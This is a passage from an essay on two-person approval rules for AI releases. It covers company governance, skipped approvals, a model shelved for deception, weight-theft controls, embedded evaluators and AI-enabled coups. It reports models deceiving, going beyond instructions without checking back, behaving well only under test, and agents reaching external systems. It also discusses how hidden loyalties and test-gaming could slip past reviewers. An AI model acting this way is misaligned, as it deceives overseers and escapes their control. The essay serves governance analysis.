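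The trustees are more independent of the chief executive than OpenAI's advisory group is, since he can't reward them with a share of the profits. Their powers concern who checks the evidence and who sits on the board. The trustees could use these powers to restrain a reckless chief executive over months or years, but they have no vote on next week's release.

Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Google may make a model that has reached a critical capability level generally available only after a corporate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The body is part of Google, so the people who can refuse a release work for the same company as the people who want it. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that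 much of the testing at all three companies was also still done in-house.

### A test in India without the board's approval

OpenAI once shared release decisions with Microsoft, its main investor, through a joint safety board set up to approve major releases of their models. In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested an early version on some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

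Formally, this was a two-key rule with keyholders from two companies, which should have made them more independent than two colleagues. It failed because Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could release it to users by itself. Britain likewise had no physical key to the American cruise missiles on its soil. OpenAI could have made the rule harder to break by keeping the model on servers that blocked public traffic until the board entered a code.

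If a partner company can skip a required approval, and the public learns of it two years later from a former employee, other skipped approvals may have gone unnoticed. The case is poor evidence about how much harm a missing approval does, because no disaster followed.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). She told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

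Jain explained the decision, but the news accounts attribute it to OpenAI and don't name the person who made it. The *Preparedness Framework* assigned it to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. Jain may have been that person, or may have given advice that Altman accepted. It is also unclear whether the board committee took part. The case therefore can't show whether a second opinion changed the outcome.

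The cancelled release does show that a company whose rules require only one approval can refuse a release it has planned and wants. Three things made this refusal easier than others might be. The model had done worse than its predecessor in direct comparisons, so nobody had to rely on a vague suspicion. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the incidents of the summer. It also had other models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and had more on the way. Refusing would be harder if a model passed its tests but worried one experienced reviewer, and the company had nothing else ready to launch.

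Shelving the public release also did not settle who inside OpenAI could use the model. Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company too, but that the bar was extremely high for models shipped to users. Giving employees a model with tools and access to company systems is also a release, and it may be more useful than a public release to an AI with goals of its own.

In November OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so it could still release an improved version later. Testing repeated versions would give a deceptive model more chances to pass. Suppose each deceptive version has a 10% chance of passing the evaluations by luck. If OpenAI tests five, the chance that at least one passes is 41%, assuming independent results. If the developers also train each version to do better on the evaluations it failed, a pass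 is even weaker evidence of safety. Before approving a later version, a keyholder should ask how many versions failed first and insist on some tests that the developers haven't seen.

### Two approvals to reach the weights

Anthropic and OpenAI both require more than one person's approval for some actions, but mainly to keep models from being stolen. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, described in a May 2025 report, are stricter safeguards for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. They include two-party authorisation for access to model weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among the controls on unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure.

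Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's monitoring, and train away its refusals. The approval rule is a good defence against this because software can withhold the weights until a second person agrees. The rule resembles the missile officers' two keys more closely than any other arrangement at AI companies does.

The requirement for a second person's approval covers employees who handle the weights, but not the executive who decides what happens to the model. American nuclear controls have the same gap, since missile technicians work under a two-person rule while the president can order a launch alone. At OpenAI, an engineer may need a colleague's approval to copy a model's weights, but the chief executive can offer that model to the public without anyone's prior approval.

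Even for weights, a second approver who handles dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, as users of programming agents do. Anthropic also has a control that doesn't depend on the approver's attention: it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are very large files. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 could leave each day (both figures are invented), copying them out would take 100 days, even if both approvers were corrupt. This limit is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as two people, so it adds more protection than a third approver from the same team would.

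A company could use the same technology for public releases. It could configure its customer-facing servers to load a new model only after the chief executive and someone chosen by the board had both entered their codes. The board could then block a release beforehand instead of only reversing it afterward.

### Outsiders who investigate and report

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators from outside organisations within Anthropic. Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

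The accord is voluntary, so auditors can't use it to stop a company from releasing a model they find unsafe. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Transluce's announcement.

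| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak with |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
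| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI with access to a handful of models and records of their reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but doesn't otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The terms don't allow Transluce to refuse or delay a release.

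Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over releases, and can raise concerns there directly. A committee that hears only from management is likely to repeat management's mistakes, so a separate source of evidence could make their errors much less correlated. The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested also had no vote, but it helped people resist misleading assistants. However, Transluce's findings may arrive after the release decision, because the pilot's schedule isn't tied to releases. OpenAI could release a model in December and the committee could read about its flaws in February. The company could prevent this by giving the committee the assessors' findings before each major release and waiting for its answer.

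Critics focused on the assessors' limited access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the pilot with the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with more staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

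thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. That seems the right judgement. The evaluators will see things that no outsider saw before, and the restriction on conversations is still a serious weakness, since employees are often the people who know which test nobody ran.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak will be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

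Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose more than an evaluation contract if it displeases Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. However, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which is more than OpenAI's pilot offers. It is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

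Evaluators with no veto depend heavily on the right to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, based partly on unnamed sources, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". Anthropic said that this did not describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. But a detail about how a model was trained may be both a trade secret and the reason to think the model is dangerous.

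The evaluators also have limits that better contracts won't remove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to tell from a test how a model will behave in other settings. If the chief executive, the board and the outside evaluator all rely on such tests, a model that behaves well only when tested will mislead all three. Evaluators may also have too little time to read the evidence themselves. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Relying on agents makes an outside review less independent of AI errors. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

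A government has more power than an evaluator. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court might eventually restrict the company, but it would be responding to releases and accidents that had already happened.

### When the keyholder is the danger

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that even an AI that obeys perfectly is dangerous if one person controls it. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems can replace these helpers, their refusal no longer protects anyone.

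The report identifies three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law or the institution. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everybody. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as planning, hacking or weapons design.

A second key would help most in preventing one person from having exclusive access to the most capable model. If running that model without its usual restrictions required a second person's agreement, a chief executive would have to recruit an accomplice, and the request itself would be a warning. This works only if the chief executive can't dismiss the second keyholder. The rule must also cover use inside the company, because a person planning a coup has no reason to offer the model to customers.

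A second key would help much less with secret loyalties. Two honest keyholders who test a model and miss its hidden loyalty will both approve its release. Finding a hidden loyalty requires checks on the training process, including records of who changed the training data and code, and a two-person rule for engineers might help more there than one for executives. A second key also wouldn't stop two leaders who wanted to gain power together. Schikora's pairs of officials colluded readily for small bribes, and a share in control of a country is a far larger reward.

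The reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also raise a problem. A model that stays within its instructions and reports its actions truthfully is safer for an honest user, but also more useful to a dishonest one. The Forethought researchers therefore want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks. That refusal would act somewhat like another keyholder, but only if no one person could remove it by retraining the model.

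### The case against a second key

One objection to requiring two keys for release is that it may protect the wrong part of the system. In 2026, AI agents reached external systems during testing, without anyone deciding to release them. A company with limited staff might improve safety more by strengthening containment than by assembling a second set of reviewers.

A second approval also takes time. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and researchers and doctors can't benefit from a model while it is delayed. Sah and Stiglitz's condition can account for this delay. Suppose one proposed release in 100 is bad, a bad release does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, and each keyholder independently errs 10% of the time in either direction. The second review is then worth having unless the delay loses more than about nine tenths of the benefit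 of a good release. If only one proposal in 10,000 is bad, the second review isn't worth having even if it causes no delay, because the benefit lost by wrongly blocking good releases exceeds the harm prevented by stopping bad ones. People who agree on the arithmetic can therefore still disagree about requiring a second approval if they have different estimates of how often a company proposes a disastrous release.

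Competition increases what a company loses by delaying a release. If a careful developer waits a month and a careless one doesn't, the public may get the careless developer's model first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements in a risk area if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

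These conditions prevent OpenAI from being less careful than its rival, but the least careful company can still lead the others to lower their standards. They also give a persuasive executive or AI a ready argument for release. A second keyholder would be useful because someone has to check whether the rival's model is as dangerous as claimed. Competition is a better reason to impose the same rule on every developer than to have no rule.

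The last objection is that two people who share a decision may each feel less responsible for it. If a release goes badly, each keyholder can say that the other approved it too, and each may have read less carefully beforehand because the other also had to approve it. Having one decision-maker makes it clear whom to blame only if people know who that is. OpenAI's rules give the final decision to one person, but the public accounts of the Astra decision don't name that person. A company with two keyholders could do better by publishing both names and, after each release, each keyholder's reasons.
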